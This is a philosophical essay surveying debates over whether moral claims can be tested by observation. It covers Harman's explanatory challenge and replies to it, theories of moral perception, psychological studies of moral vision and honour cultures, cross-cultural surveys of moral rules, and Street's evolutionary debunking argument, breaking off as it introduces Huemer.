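Realists could avoid this argument altogether if Harman was wrong to assume that we have evidence only for what helps to explain our observations. The falling barometer, a problem for Sturgeon, is also a problem for Harman, because it is evidence of a storm that doesn't explain its fall. Schechter gives a similar example in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*. You can know that a pot of water on the stove will boil, although the boiling hasn't happened yet and so plays no part in explaining your belief.

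Joshua Schechter thinks Harman's principle can be repaired. On his version, we stop being justified in believing in a kind of thing if we have good reason to think it plays no part in the best explanation of any of our evidence, unless the evidence itself already includes it. This still lets us predict a storm from a barometer reading. Tomorrow's storm doesn't have to explain the reading, because storms help explain other things we have evidence of, such as flattened fences and flooded cellars. We trust barometers only because we can check them against storms.

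Schechter thinks the repaired challenge is most serious for non-naturalists, who usually deny that moral facts cause anything. They can't easily use Sturgeon's examples, because they have to say that Hitler's racism and megalomania explained his conduct and that "depravity" is a loose term for these traits. A naturalist who identifies rightness with, say, the satisfaction of preferences can meet the challenge more easily, since preferences explain many things.

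Thomson accepted in 1996 that moral facts don't explain natural facts, but held that we can know some of them anyway. One argument for this is that evidence sometimes explains the thing it is evidence for. The heat under a pot is evidence that the water will boil, and it is also why the water will boil. Similarly, if Alice returned a bicycle because she had promised to, that is evidence that she acted justly, and it may also be what made her action just. But we learned that heat boils water by watching pots, whereas watching people keep promises can't teach us that keeping them is just, so this argument doesn't give us a way to test that principle.

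Elizabeth Tropman argued in 2013 that the demand for explanation is misguided. In her example, a critic says that we can trust our belief that Alice acted justly only if the justice of her action explains why Charles believes the same. Tropman objected that this makes sense only if Charles's belief is credible to begin with, and the critic doubts that such beliefs are credible. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, argues that the objection fails because the critic asks why Charles has the belief, and we can explain that without assuming the belief is credible. Similarly, a doctor can learn a lot by asking why a patient is convinced that the room is spinning.

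McGrath separates confirmation from explanation, but she still thinks that moral explanations differ metaphysically from certain kinds of non-moral explanation. Schechter's principle is about whether we should believe in moral facts at all, so it is consistent with McGrath's view that experience can support one moral claim over another for people who already have some moral beliefs.

### Whether other norms explain anything

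Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, grants Harman that moral facts cause nothing and argues that the same is true of facts about justified belief. If you return a lost wallet because it is the right thing to do, Koons thinks that what moves you is your *belief* that it is right. But if you believe a theory because the evidence justifies it, we can equally say that what moves you is your belief that the evidence justifies it. Scientists can't do without the distinction between justified and unjustified beliefs. So if Harman's demand eliminates morality, it also eliminates the standards that scientists, including Harman himself, use to judge theories.

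One could answer that justification is closely related to reliability, which does explain things. For example, a laboratory that tests drugs with reliable methods will have fewer of its results overturned. Koons replies that even if justification consists in beliefs having the right causes, those causes produce the effects, not the fact that they are the right ones. This seems too strict, since by the same reasoning the accuracy of Harman's watch would never explain why it agrees with the radio.

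Koons's own defence of morality may not satisfy realists. He thinks we are entitled to keep moral talk because it is part of a practice that serves us well. He also thinks moral claims can be true even if no moral entities exist, just as claims about the average American mother can be true though no such woman exists. But if we are entitled to moral claims because they are useful, we don't yet have a reason to think they are true independently of what people think.

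David Enoch tries to give realists a reason to believe in normative truths whether or not those truths explain anything. According to Schechter, Enoch agrees that we should believe in electrons because we need them to explain things. He adds that explaining is not the only project we can't avoid, since we also have to decide what to do. Enoch argues that deliberating about a hard choice makes sense only if there is an answer to what we should do. He infers that we are justified in believing in normative truths. His argument relies heavily on the claim that we need normative truths to deliberate.

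### Knowing what we ought to do

In *Good as Usual* (2025), which collects and expands his work on values, Williamson argues that we can know and describe values in much the same way as other features of reality. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks values are a special case. In a 2022 paper, he argues that critics have not met this burden, because none of the main current theories of knowledge requires a fact to cause our belief in it.

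One such theory says that a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and couldn't easily have been false. Critics object that if we had grown up in a society that accepted slavery, we would have accepted it too. Williamson answers that if we had grown up among people who were sure the earth is flat, we would have believed it too, yet we know it is round. The possibility of growing up in a mistaken society doesn't prevent us from knowing something unless it could easily have happened.

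The comparison shows that a different upbringing does not by itself rule out moral knowledge. But flat-earthers could discover their mistake by sailing round the world, and it is less clear how people who accept slavery could discover theirs. Williamson also argues on the assumption that there are moral truths, so someone who doubts this, such as an error theorist, can agree that we would know such truths if there were any.

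In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), remarks for a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, Justin Clarke-Doane accepts that normative claims often state truths that don't depend on us, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane objects that this knowledge would not settle what to do.

Suppose in some situation we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community uses the word "ought" for a slightly different property, which Clarke-Doane calls ought-twin, and in this situation we ought-twin *not* to kill. Both communities speak truly, and they needn't disagree about any fact. A visitor who knows everything about both properties still has to decide whether to kill. Telling her that she ought to go by what she ought to do doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to go by what she ought-twin to do.

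Realists might reply that the first property is more natural, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an answer from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different properties, and one property happens to be more natural because all the food that community likes contains a certain chemical element. We wouldn't conclude that this community has better taste in food. Another reply is that knowing you ought to do something just is settling on doing it. Clarke-Doane answers that if settling is another fact, there will be a settling-twin as well, and if it is a commitment or an intention, the realist has conceded the non-cognitivist's main point.

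The argument does not show that moral claims are false or that we can't test them. If Clarke-Doane is right, we would still have to decide whether to avoid wrong acts even if we had a meter that beeped near them and somehow knew that it worked. Mackie thought that objective values would leave nothing further to decide, because anyone who knew them would have a reason to follow them. So Clarke-Doane can agree with Williamson that there are moral facts, and with Mackie that nothing in the world has the authority people expected moral facts to have.

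Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need normative knowledge to decide. If you see a child drowning, you need to know that she will die without help and that you can reach her, but you don't need to check that it would be good to save her. If most deliberation is like this, Enoch's argument faces a serious problem, because we can decide what to do without the truths he considers indispensable.

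## Whether wrongness can be seen, 2004–2026

Sturgeon and Railton tried to show that moral facts help to cause things people observe. Other philosophers make the bolder claim that people sometimes observe the moral facts themselves. Suppose a woman comes home and finds a stranger hurting an old man for entertainment. On this view, what she sees and hears justifies her in believing that the act is wrong, much as seeing a cat on the mat justifies her in believing that the cat is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* defines the thesis as the claim that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without inference from other beliefs.

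If people can see wrongness, onlookers can check the sentence "whenever someone tortures an animal for fun, the act is wrong" case by case. It would then be a counterexample to Quine, who denied that moral principles imply sentences of the form "whenever this, that" whose second half is both moral and observable.

### Seeing a wrong act and seeing that it is wrong

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, distinguishes seeing an act that is wrong from seeing its wrongness. A dog that watches a man slash his neighbour's tyres sees an act that is wrong, but it presumably can't see the act's wrongness, any more than it can see the beauty of a painting. Seeing *that* the act is wrong takes more still, because it involves a moral concept. Audi thinks a person could perceive wrongness without this concept. For example, a child too young to understand injustice might still be disturbed to see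 someone give medicine to a feverish boy and none to an equally feverish girl.

Harman had already accepted that an onlooker can see that burning a cat is wrong, if "see" means only that the onlooker immediately judges it wrong. So the dispute is about whether the onlooker perceives the wrongness itself, as they perceive the colour of the flames. The use of the word "see" doesn't settle this. Väyrynen (2017) points out in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that physicists talk of seeing a proton when they see a vapour trail, which doesn't show that anyone can perceive protons.

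Suppose a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him. On Audi's account, an onlooker sees the spilling and senses that something is badly out of place, and the two merge into a single experience. Audi doesn't claim that wrongness has a shape or colour. He compares the experience with hearing a melody in the wind as it blows through open drainpipes, which takes musical sensibility but no extra sense organ.

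In another of Audi's examples, someone watches a domineering man squeeze a smaller man's hand until it reddens, and realizes only later that this was intimidation. This seems to me to count slightly against the theory, since the onlooker was no longer watching by then. If people can reach a moral verdict by thinking about a scene later, perhaps in the other cases they reach it by thinking very quickly.

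### Alice and her neighbours

Defenders of the thesis, whom the encyclopedia calls perceptualists, have two main reasons for it. The first is economy. If ordinary perception justifies moral beliefs, we need not posit Mackie's special faculty, and moral knowledge poses no sceptical problems beyond those that perception already poses. The second is that most people never reflect on thought experiments such as runaway trolleys, yet they seem to have many justified moral beliefs. McGrath stresses how much moral thinking draws on particular cases. When we advise a friend to leave a partner, for example, we usually think of relationships we have known rather than general principles.

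McGrath's 2004 paper contains a case that looks like a real test of a moral claim. Alice believes homosexuality is wrong because she has learned that the scriptures say so. Then she gets to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, and gradually comes to think there is nothing wrong with their relationship. McGrath stipulates that Alice doesn't infer this from some fact about them, such as that they are monogamous or put each other's needs first. By the principles she accepts, such facts wouldn't be enough.

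Alice's experience overturned her principle, so it doesn't merely reflect that principle. But she may simply have changed her mind because she came to like Bob and Chuck, just as someone who grows fond of a neighbour may stop minding that he cheats on his taxes. Her change of mind is still fairly good evidence that the relationship does no harm, since she would probably have noticed and felt differently if Bob had been cruel to Chuck. Her disagreement with her church, though, is about whether a harmless relationship can be wrong, and living next door doesn't seem to bear on that.

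Audi compares seeing wrongness to seeing emotions. We can see that a man is furious from his red face and his screaming, although a good actor could produce the same signs. We see anger through its effects but wrongness through its grounds, the features that make the act wrong. Audi asks why this difference should matter, since we can know a thing by its causes as well as by its effects. For ordinary knowledge it may not. But the analogy has the same weakness as McNaughton's comparison with seeing that a friend is worried, because we can ask people how they feel but cannot check in the same way whether spilling the tea is wrong.

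### Can something that causes nothing be seen?

The oldest objection is that we can't perceive moral properties, because we perceive only what affects our senses and moral properties affect nothing. Justin McBrayer replied in 2010 that the objection fails on each of the three most popular kinds of realism.

- If wrongness is like colour, it needs no causal power of its own. On the usual account of colours, other properties of a brown chair cause us to see brown, and we still see that the chair is brown.
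- If wrongness is a natural property, it can affect us in the same way as other natural properties.
- If wrongness is non-natural, it still depends necessarily on natural features that do affect us. McBrayer thinks that the objector really wants a connection between moral facts and beliefs that is not accidental, and that supervenience provides one.

Audi similarly answers that when you recognize your friend Rosaria in an airport, the colours and shapes you see cause the recognition, not the property of being Rosaria. The encyclopedia adds that the objection threatens too much, because by the same reasoning the colours and shapes of a pine tree would leave nothing for its being a pine to cause.

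The replies for colour-like and natural properties seem adequate, although they commit the realist to views that many realists reject. The reply for non-naturalists is weaker than it appears, because supervenience ties wrongness to natural features but does not guarantee that anyone's reaction to those features is correct. The teacher who scolds a left-handed boy is also reacting to natural features, and is mistaken.

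### What wrongness looks like

Another objection is that perception can justify a belief about a property only if there is some way the property looks, and that wrongness doesn't look like anything. McBrayer answers that many properties we perceive have no single look. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun both look dangerous, but they don't look alike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the answer incomplete, because the objectors probably mean what the experience of seeing wrongness is like, and McBrayer doesn't discuss that sense of "looks".

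Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, presses the objection by asking how people learn to recognize things. Someone learns to recognize pine trees by seeing several, which look similar, and hearing that they are pines. Memory then pairs the look with the category. People can't learn to recognize wrongness this way, because burning a cat, cheating on a wife and committing corporate fraud have nothing visible in common. More specific moral words don't help much. A medieval torturer and a half-hearted lover who flirts with someone else in front of you to hurt you are both cruel, but their acts look nothing alike.

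Reiland thinks the best comparison is with the meanings of words. "Ophthalmologist" and "eye doctor" mean the same thing but don't look or sound alike. If we hear meanings at all, it is because our knowledge of English affects what we hear. Similarly, if people see wrongness, a feeling or judgement must first arise and then alter what they see, an influence philosophers call cognitive penetration. So the looks objection does not refute the thesis. But on this account, the experience of wrongness would depend on what the viewer already feels or believes, and that kind of dependence makes observations suspect as tests.

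### Novels and runaway trolleys

People also form moral beliefs about things they have never witnessed. Daniel Wodak points out that when we imagine a runaway trolley and judge that someone should pull the lever, there is no trolley to perceive. James Hutton describes a reader who is moved by a book about the brutalities of slavery and concludes that slavery is wrong. Wodak thinks intuition explains our judgments about both imagined cases and those we witness, while Hutton thinks emotion does. Both conclude that we don't need perception as a separate source of moral beliefs.

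Perceptualists can reply that they claim only that perception justifies *some* moral beliefs. They then need another account of how we know about the imagined cases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if that account works equally well for witnessed cases, perception is unnecessary. McGrath's work suggests one answer, that we judge imagined cases by drawing on real ones we remember. That is plausible for a father hugging his child, but less so for pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, which few of us have seen.

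Väyrynen develops the point with photographs. A picture of a child living in abject poverty on the street strikes us as showing something bad, much as meeting the child would. An imagined hit-and-run also strikes us as bad, though less vividly. It would be odd if we had one ability for judging what we see and another for judging what we picture or read about.

This matters more for testing than for knowledge. A chemist who imagines dipping litmus paper into a jar learns nothing about what is in the jar. But people who only imagine the burning cat condemn the act as firmly as people who see it, which suggests that people learn from the real fire that a cat is burning but nothing more about whether burning cats is wrong. Real encounters sometimes change minds when imagination has not, but in many of these cases people learn a non-moral fact, such as how much something hurts.

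### The viewer who feels no empathy

The arguments so far defend moral perception against objections. Preston Werner offers a positive argument for it in *Moral perception and the contents of experience* (2016), using a method Susanna Siegel developed for other properties. In one of Siegel's examples, we watch the silhouettes of two objects on a screen. In one display, the first object bumps into the second, which rolls away. In the other, the second object starts moving whenever the first does and keeps a steady distance from it. The two displays feel different to watch, and Siegel argues that the best explanation is that we see causation only in the first display.

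Werner compares two people who see children set fire to a cat. Norma is an ordinary adult. Pathos can work out what others are feeling and knows that the cat is in agony, but he doesn't feel empathy. (Werner draws on psychological research on people who lack it.) Their experiences surely differ, and Werner considers whether the difference could lie in what they judge, want or intuit. Pathos may have learned to judge that such acts are wrong, and may for some practical reason want the cat's suffering to end, but the scene still won't affect him emotionally. Werner concludes that badness is part of Norma's experience but not of Pathos's.

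Reiland's simpler explanation is that Norma feels empathy and Pathos doesn't. Werner set up the case this way, and empathy feels like something. Norma sees the fire, feels for the cat, and judges that the children are doing wrong. A further step, in which her feeling alters what she sees, would explain neither her judgement nor how her experience differs from Pathos's, so Reiland calls it redundant.

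Väyrynen thinks Norma makes an inference so habitual that she doesn't notice it. A trained physicist thinks of a proton just as quickly on seeing a vapour trail, but few people would conclude that protons have entered the physicist's visual experience. In another example, Greg, a wine maker, classifies a wine as fine based on various qualities he tastes in it, while Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness. If both can identify the same fine wines, they may differ only in that Michael's response is quicker and blends more smoothly with his pleasure.

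Someone might object that moral experiences resist our beliefs as visual illusions do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we measure them, and a utilitarian who has concluded that burning the cat is justified may be unable to stop seeing it as wrong. Väyrynen replies that habits of thought and feeling can be just as stubborn. He also considers how people check their impressions. To find out whether a barn is only a façade, we look behind it. When we suspect that a moral reaction is mistaken, we usually think about what we may have overlooked or imagine the situation from someone else's side, as we would when checking a piece of reasoning.

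These rival explanations show that Werner's contrast gives little reason to think that wrongness is ever part of experience, though they don't prove that it never is. The contrast could not support realism in any case, because Werner assumes non-sceptical realism in arguing that badness is what Norma perceives. An error theorist could accept everything about Norma and Pathos, and even that badness appears in Norma's experience. Mackie, an error theorist, thought that wrongness seems to be in the act but isn't.

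### Words that pop out

In 2014 Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel published three experiments on whether morality influences vision. They flashed strings of letters on a screen, so briefly that people could barely make them out, and asked whether each string was a word. Participants correctly identified moral words more often than non-moral ones. This advantage disappeared when the words stayed on the screen long enough to read easily, and also when they went by too fast to see at all. Gantman and Van Bavel called the advantage the moral pop-out effect and suggested that moral concerns shape what reaches awareness.

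Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl responded in 2015 with three experiments that used the same method but replaced the moral words with words from non-moral categories, such as fashion. "Pajamas" and "stiletto" popped out too. They attributed this to people recognizing a word more easily after seeing a related one, as "nurse" is easier to recognize after "doctor". Moral words such as "punishment" and "victim" are related to one another, while the non-moral words in the original experiments were not. If so, the effect comes from memory, and any list of related words would produce it.

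Gantman and Van Bavel did not accept this. On a simple version of the memory explanation, thinking about justice should make related words easier to recognize, but in 2016 they reported that exposure to justice weakens the effect. In 2020 they and their colleagues measured electrical activity in the brain during the task. The activity differed between words and non-words about 200 milliseconds after they appeared, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. They inferred that moral content makes a difference after the first stage of visual processing but before later memory processing. This claim is narrower than the claim that morality changes what people see, and Firestone and Scholl can still reply that recognizing a word is not the same as seeing it.

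The wider evidence for cognitive penetration is also weak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have attributed many of the supposed effects to shifts of attention or poor methods, and learning to recognize things seems to change the perceptual parts of the brain rather than the parts that would store new beliefs.

Even a robust pop-out effect would not establish moral perception, because someone who quickly spots the word "victim" has detected a word, not a wrong act. The effect could show that people's moral concerns make them alert to certain things, but not that those concerns are correct.

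### Attention without moral content

Vance and Werner suggested in 2022 that virtuous people may be better perceivers because they attend to the right things, whether or not wrongness itself appears in their experience. For example, an experienced nurse entering a ward may at once notice a patient's clenched hands, while a visitor notices the flowers. In her later work, McGrath similarly holds that training can make someone's perceptual system pick up morally relevant signs, such as the whimper of a kicked dog, and that the resulting moral belief counts as perceptual if the system reliably tracks the moral facts. Neither account requires the person to perceive anything beyond ordinary shapes and sounds.

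This account avoids the looks objection and doesn't depend on cognitive penetration. People surely differ in what they notice, and moral education surely affects this. But attention reveals only the clenched hands and the whimper. A sadist may listen for the whimper as carefully as the nurse does and judge it differently, and attention doesn't explain why the nurse is right. Attention does help when people share a principle and one of them has overlooked a fact that falls under it. For example, the visitor agrees that the patient needs help once someone points out the patient's hands.

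### Faraci's fake cat

In *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2015), Faraci raises the most serious difficulty for testing morality by observation. Faraci grants that people perceive wrongness and asks what it would take for this perception to give them knowledge.

The argument begins with an example in which Norm and Vera are driving in the country when a bus cuts them off. Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. If Vera had staged the incident and only acted angry, Norm would still have seen her as angry, so his perception of anger rests on his experience of her scowl. That perception can give him knowledge only if he already knows that scowls go with anger, at least in Vera.

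Faraci then does the same with the cat. The objection to Sturgeon's test was that we can't take away the wrongness of the act without also changing its natural features. Faraci avoids this by changing the natural features and keeping the appearances. Sam comes round the corner and sees a lifelike mechanical cat in holographic flames. Nothing wrong is happening, but Sam will surely see it as wrong. Faraci mentions the "incredible alternative" that Sam would realize the cat was a fake because he failed to perceive any wrongness. Likewise, if Bob and Chuck had been two straight actors rehearsing for a play, Alice would still have changed her mind. So moral perception rests on the experience of non-moral features, and it can give Sam knowledge only if he already knows something that connects those features with wrongness.

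An observer might say he knows that tormenting cats is wrong because he has often seen cats in torment, seen each time that it was wrong, and generalized. But each time, his perception of wrongness must have relied on some connecting principle, perhaps that causing suffering is wrong. If he learned that principle in the same way, he needed another one. To stop the regress, he must know at least one moral principle by some means other than perception. Someone who sees a puddle and thinks "H2O" also relies on a connecting belief, that water is H2O, but scientists established that belief by examining samples in ways that didn't presuppose it.

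The independence requirement applies here too. If Sam sees the burning as wrong only because he already accepts that causing suffering is wrong, his experience can't be the first test of that principle, just as the hedonist couldn't test her theory with judgements that depended on it. His experience could still help test other moral claims.

Faraci allows one exception. Vera doesn't need a principle connecting certain shapes and colours with buses, perhaps because seeing those shapes and colours in that arrangement just is what seeing a bus is like. If seeing suffering were what seeing wrongness is like, no connecting principle would be needed there either. But the case of Norma and Pathos makes this hard to believe. Werner's argument for moral perception depends on a difference between seeing the torture and seeing that it is wrong, and Faraci uses that difference against the perceptualist.

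According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Werner replied in 2018 that Faraci asks too much, because we can know by sight that there is a chair in the room without being able to state a theory of chairs. We need information, stored below the level of belief, that makes the step from shapes to chairs reliable. If moral perception relies on similar information, it can give us knowledge without prior moral beliefs.

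The reply seems right about chairs, and it may be right about moral knowledge if people's moral reactions are reliable. But we have excellent evidence that our perception of chairs is reliable, because we can check it by sitting on them. In *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*, Faraci demands that perceptualists do better than the intuitionists they hope to replace, who have always found it hard to explain how anyone could have moral knowledge. An unconscious mechanism that reliably detects wrongness needs explaining as much as a reliable intuition does.

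Siegel's work on perception shows what can happen when the stored information is bad. Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, her fear makes him look angry to her, and she takes his look as confirmation. Some philosophers would say that the experience still justifies her belief until she learns about the influence of her fear. They compare her to someone wearing sunglasses, whose beliefs rest on what they see and not on the glasses. The influence of an upbringing is harder to remove than sunglasses, however. And while the comparison may give a fair account of when Jill is reasonable, her experience is still not a good test of whether Jack is angry.

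Even if Werner is right, there is also a limit on which moral properties anyone could see. Elijah Chudnoff gives the example of a car parked next to a fire hydrant. You can see the car, the hydrant and the small gap between them, but you know the car is parked illegally only because you know the law. Werner (2019), in *Which Moral Properties Are Eligible for Perceptual Awareness?*, resists extending this to all moral cases. When Esther sees Lenny berating Mary and Mary crying, it is at least possible that the wrongness is part of her experience. But Werner concludes that people can probably perceive only that something is good or bad, or that it counts for or against an act, and not what is right or wrong all things considered.

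If so, the surgeon in Harman's hospital could at best perceive that there is something bad about cutting up the man in Room 306 and something bad about letting five patients die. He could not perceive which he should do, and moral theories disagree most often about questions of that kind.

### Evidence of what makes an act wrong

*Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) argues that observation can justify moral beliefs directly, without claiming that we can see wrongness. Its example is a man in a coffee shop who snaps at his server. Assuming that this was wrong, evidence that he caused the server distress is at least some evidence that he acted wrongly. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, such evidence is enough to justify the belief that he acted wrongly, without any inference. The paper calls this kind of evidence transparent.

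The proposal has the advantages of making no claim about what wrongness looks like or what people without empathy experience, requiring no faculty of rational intuition, and offering an answer to Harman. The server's distress causes a bystander to notice it and is also part of what makes the act wrong, so the bystander's observations are not wholly unconnected to moral facts.

It is less satisfying as an answer to Faraci. Suppose two customers see the man snap and the server's face fall. One concludes that he acted wrongly. The other, who thinks paying customers may speak as they like to whoever serves them, does not. They have the same evidence about the server, so if the first customer is justified and the second is mistaken, the difference must come from something they had before they entered the shop. The first customer may have the better moral outlook and need no argument for it. But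 both would have expected a server to look upset after such treatment, so the server's distress favours neither view.

Observation can still correct the first customer's judgement of this particular act. She might learn, for example, that the two men are old friends who always talk to each other like this and that the server was pretending to be hurt.

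## What moral realism itself predicts, 1977–2026

The two customers who disagree about the server can't settle their dispute by looking more closely, but anyone can observe that they disagree and find out how many people would side with each. If there are moral truths and people can discover them, we might expect opinions about right and wrong to converge over time, as opinions about the age of the earth have. So realism might predict something about what people will come to believe, even if no moral claim predicts anything by itself.

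### Mackie on differing moral codes

Mackie thought that the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes was evidence against realism. He called this the argument from relativity and offered it alongside his argument from queerness. He knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they disagree because their evidence is incomplete, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He found this easier to believe than that societies perceive objective values and mostly perceive them badly.

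The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) identifies a gap in this argument. Mackie's explanation of monogamy could be correct whether or not monogamy is objectively better than the alternatives. If it is correct, the variety of moral codes doesn't support realism, but there could still be moral facts. The variety counts against realism only if realism makes it less probable, and realism alone doesn't. A realist could hold that moral truths lie entirely beyond human understanding, in which case no amount of disagreement would be surprising.

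Moral realism makes a prediction only with an auxiliary assumption about our access to moral truths. David Wiggins supplied one in 1987: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence". Favourable circumstances are usually those in which people know the relevant non-moral facts, reason well and aren't defending their own interests. Most realists accept some such assumption, since few people would care about moral truths that nobody could know.

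The assumption makes realism riskier, and Richard Boyd, a naturalist, accepted a good deal of that risk when he predicted in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all the moral disagreements that arise in ordinary life. On his view, almost all of them are like the two politicians' dispute about punishment, which crime statistics could settle. His prediction fails if many of these disagreements persist among people who agree on the non-moral facts.

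### Insults in Michigan

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some disputes probably would survive. Their main evidence came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who had studied why white men in the American South are more often violent than those in the North. Nisbett and Cohen attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honour, in which a man must respond forcefully to an insult. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions of Britain. A herd is much easier to steal than a field of wheat, so a herder gains from being known to retaliate.

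*Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, reports on letters that Nisbett and Cohen sent to employers across the United States. The supposed applicant was a hardworking 27-year-old with one conviction, either for killing a man who had boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and then challenged him to a fight, or for stealing cars when his family needed money. Nisbett and Cohen assessed 112 replies. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but no more sympathetic to the thief, which makes it unlikely that southern employers were just kinder to everyone.

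Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues ran the laboratory experiments in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* on white male students at the University of Michigan. In one, students gave a saliva sample and then walked down a narrow corridor, where an actor bumped into some of them and called each an "asshole". They gave another sample a few minutes later. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% in insulted southerners and about 40% in southerners who were not insulted. In northerners it rose by about 35% to 40% whether or not they were insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14% in insulted southerners and 5% in insulted northerners.

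Doris and Plakias thought realists would struggle to attribute this difference to unfavourable circumstances. Northern and southern employers read the same letter, so they didn't disagree about what the applicant had done. Southerners weren't defending their own interests, since they were excusing a stranger from Michigan. And apart from the attitudes in dispute, there is no sign that southerners reason less well.

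This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the experiments measured how people react, and Boyd's prediction is about what people would think after learning more and reflecting. Nobody gave the employers evidence about how many deaths honour codes cause, or asked them a month later whether they stood by their replies. Salivary hormones are also a poor guide to moral opinion, because a man may be furious at an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. Fraser and Hauser objected in 2010 that northerners and southerners both disapprove of violence after an insult and differ only in how strongly. The division into North and South is crude too. *Beyond the Dichotomy* (Lopez et al., 2024) notes that researchers have relied almost entirely on a two-way classification of states, and proposes a continuous index instead.

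Realists can also reply using Nisbett and Cohen's own theory. As *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) describes it, honour norms may be a way of deterring attack. If so, herders with no police and farmers with good courts might share the principle that people may do what is necessary to protect their families, but apply it under different conditions. This reply doesn't work for the modern South, which has police and hardly any herders.

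Other studies concern principles more directly. Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas don't judge a harmful action to be worse than a failure to act that does the same harm, while Maya in nearby towns and Western internet users think the action is much worse. Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies in 2016. Whether someone had done harm on purpose greatly affected people's verdicts in some, including both of the Western ones, and had little or no effect in others. The rural Maya don't seem to be missing any non-moral fact that would explain their judgment. Western philosophers who know all the usual arguments also disagree about whether killing is worse than letting die.

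Realists can reply, as Derek Parfit did, that it is too early to draw conclusions from philosophers' disagreements, because people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. He may have been right, but present disagreement cannot refute a prediction of eventual agreement that has no date.

### Rules that most societies share

Moral agreement is also evidence, and there is a lot of it. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a study of what anthropologists had written about ethics in 60 societies. They looked for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They could tell whether a society considered the behaviour good or bad in 962 cases, and in 961 of them the society considered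 it good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

Curry, Mark Alfano and Marc Cheong later extended the survey to another 196 societies, using software that counted words associated with each kind of behaviour. They reported in 2024 that most of the seven kinds appeared in most societies and in every region of the world. Counting words is a weaker method because it can show that anthropologists wrote about bravery, but not that the people they described approved of it.

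A realist who thinks people can discover moral truths would expect some rules to turn up everywhere. But Curry and his colleagues chose their seven kinds of behaviour from a theory that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and that theory predicts the same result whether or not there are moral facts. The 961 cases also don't show what people think when the rules conflict, which is when they usually argue. Knowing that every society approves of both loyalty and fairness doesn't help someone choose between hiring her brother and hiring the best candidate.

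The list includes deference, which is awkward for realists who want to use the study. Many people who have thought about obeying superiors no longer regard it as a virtue in itself. If they are right, a rule can be nearly universal without being true, and something other than truth explains why it is so widespread.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection is that other cause. Schechter discusses the argument as it applies to morality. In outline, it goes like this:

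1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of our moral beliefs.
2. It favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.
3. There are a great many possible sets of moral beliefs.
4. So if moral truths are independent of us, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our moral beliefs were mostly true.

Charles Darwin gave an example in 1871 of how our moral beliefs might have been different. If humans were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

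Street's argument shows a conflict between two things that realists usually believe: that moral truths are independent of us, and that we know many of them. It doesn't show that there are no moral truths, and Street recommends giving up their independence instead. Schechter thinks that evolution makes the problem vivid but isn't essential to it. Anyone who holds that moral facts cause nothing must explain how our moral beliefs come to match them, even if those beliefs have a source other than evolution.

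Some realists answer that reason has corrected the moral beliefs evolution gave us. Street replies that reflection has to start from beliefs we already have, and if those are wildly wrong, making them consistent won't make them true. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau propose that the concept of morality fixes some moral truths. On this view, creatures with beliefs far enough from the moral truth wouldn't be thinking about morality at all, so their beliefs wouldn't count as mistaken moral beliefs. Schechter objects that this limits how wrong our moral beliefs can be but still allows them to be very wrong.

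David Enoch's reply relies on a third factor that connects moral beliefs with moral truths. If survival is at least somewhat good, natural selection will tend to produce roughly true moral beliefs, because it favours creatures who value what helps them survive. Moral facts need not have caused anything. The explanation assumes that survival is good, which is itself a moral claim. Schechter thinks this is legitimate, because Street asked for an explanation of our reliability, not for proof of it. But almost any evolved creature could defend its moral beliefs this way. Darwin's bee-women, for example, could say that the good of the hive is what matters and that natural selection luckily gave them beliefs that promote it.

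If Enoch's reply works, it removes a difference between what he and Street expect to observe. Both expect the most widespread moral beliefs to be those that helped our ancestors leave descendants, such as the belief that parents should care for their children. Neither would be surprised by Curry's results, so the likelihood ratio between their views is about 1 on that evidence. To find evidence on which they differ, we need moral beliefs that spread although natural selection gives us no reason to expect them.

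### Huemer on the spread of liberal values

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, claims to have found observations that moral realism predicts. His evidence is the spread of liberal values, by which he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing needless violence and coercion. Most societies in history rejected these values, but over the past few centuries they have spread to much of the world.

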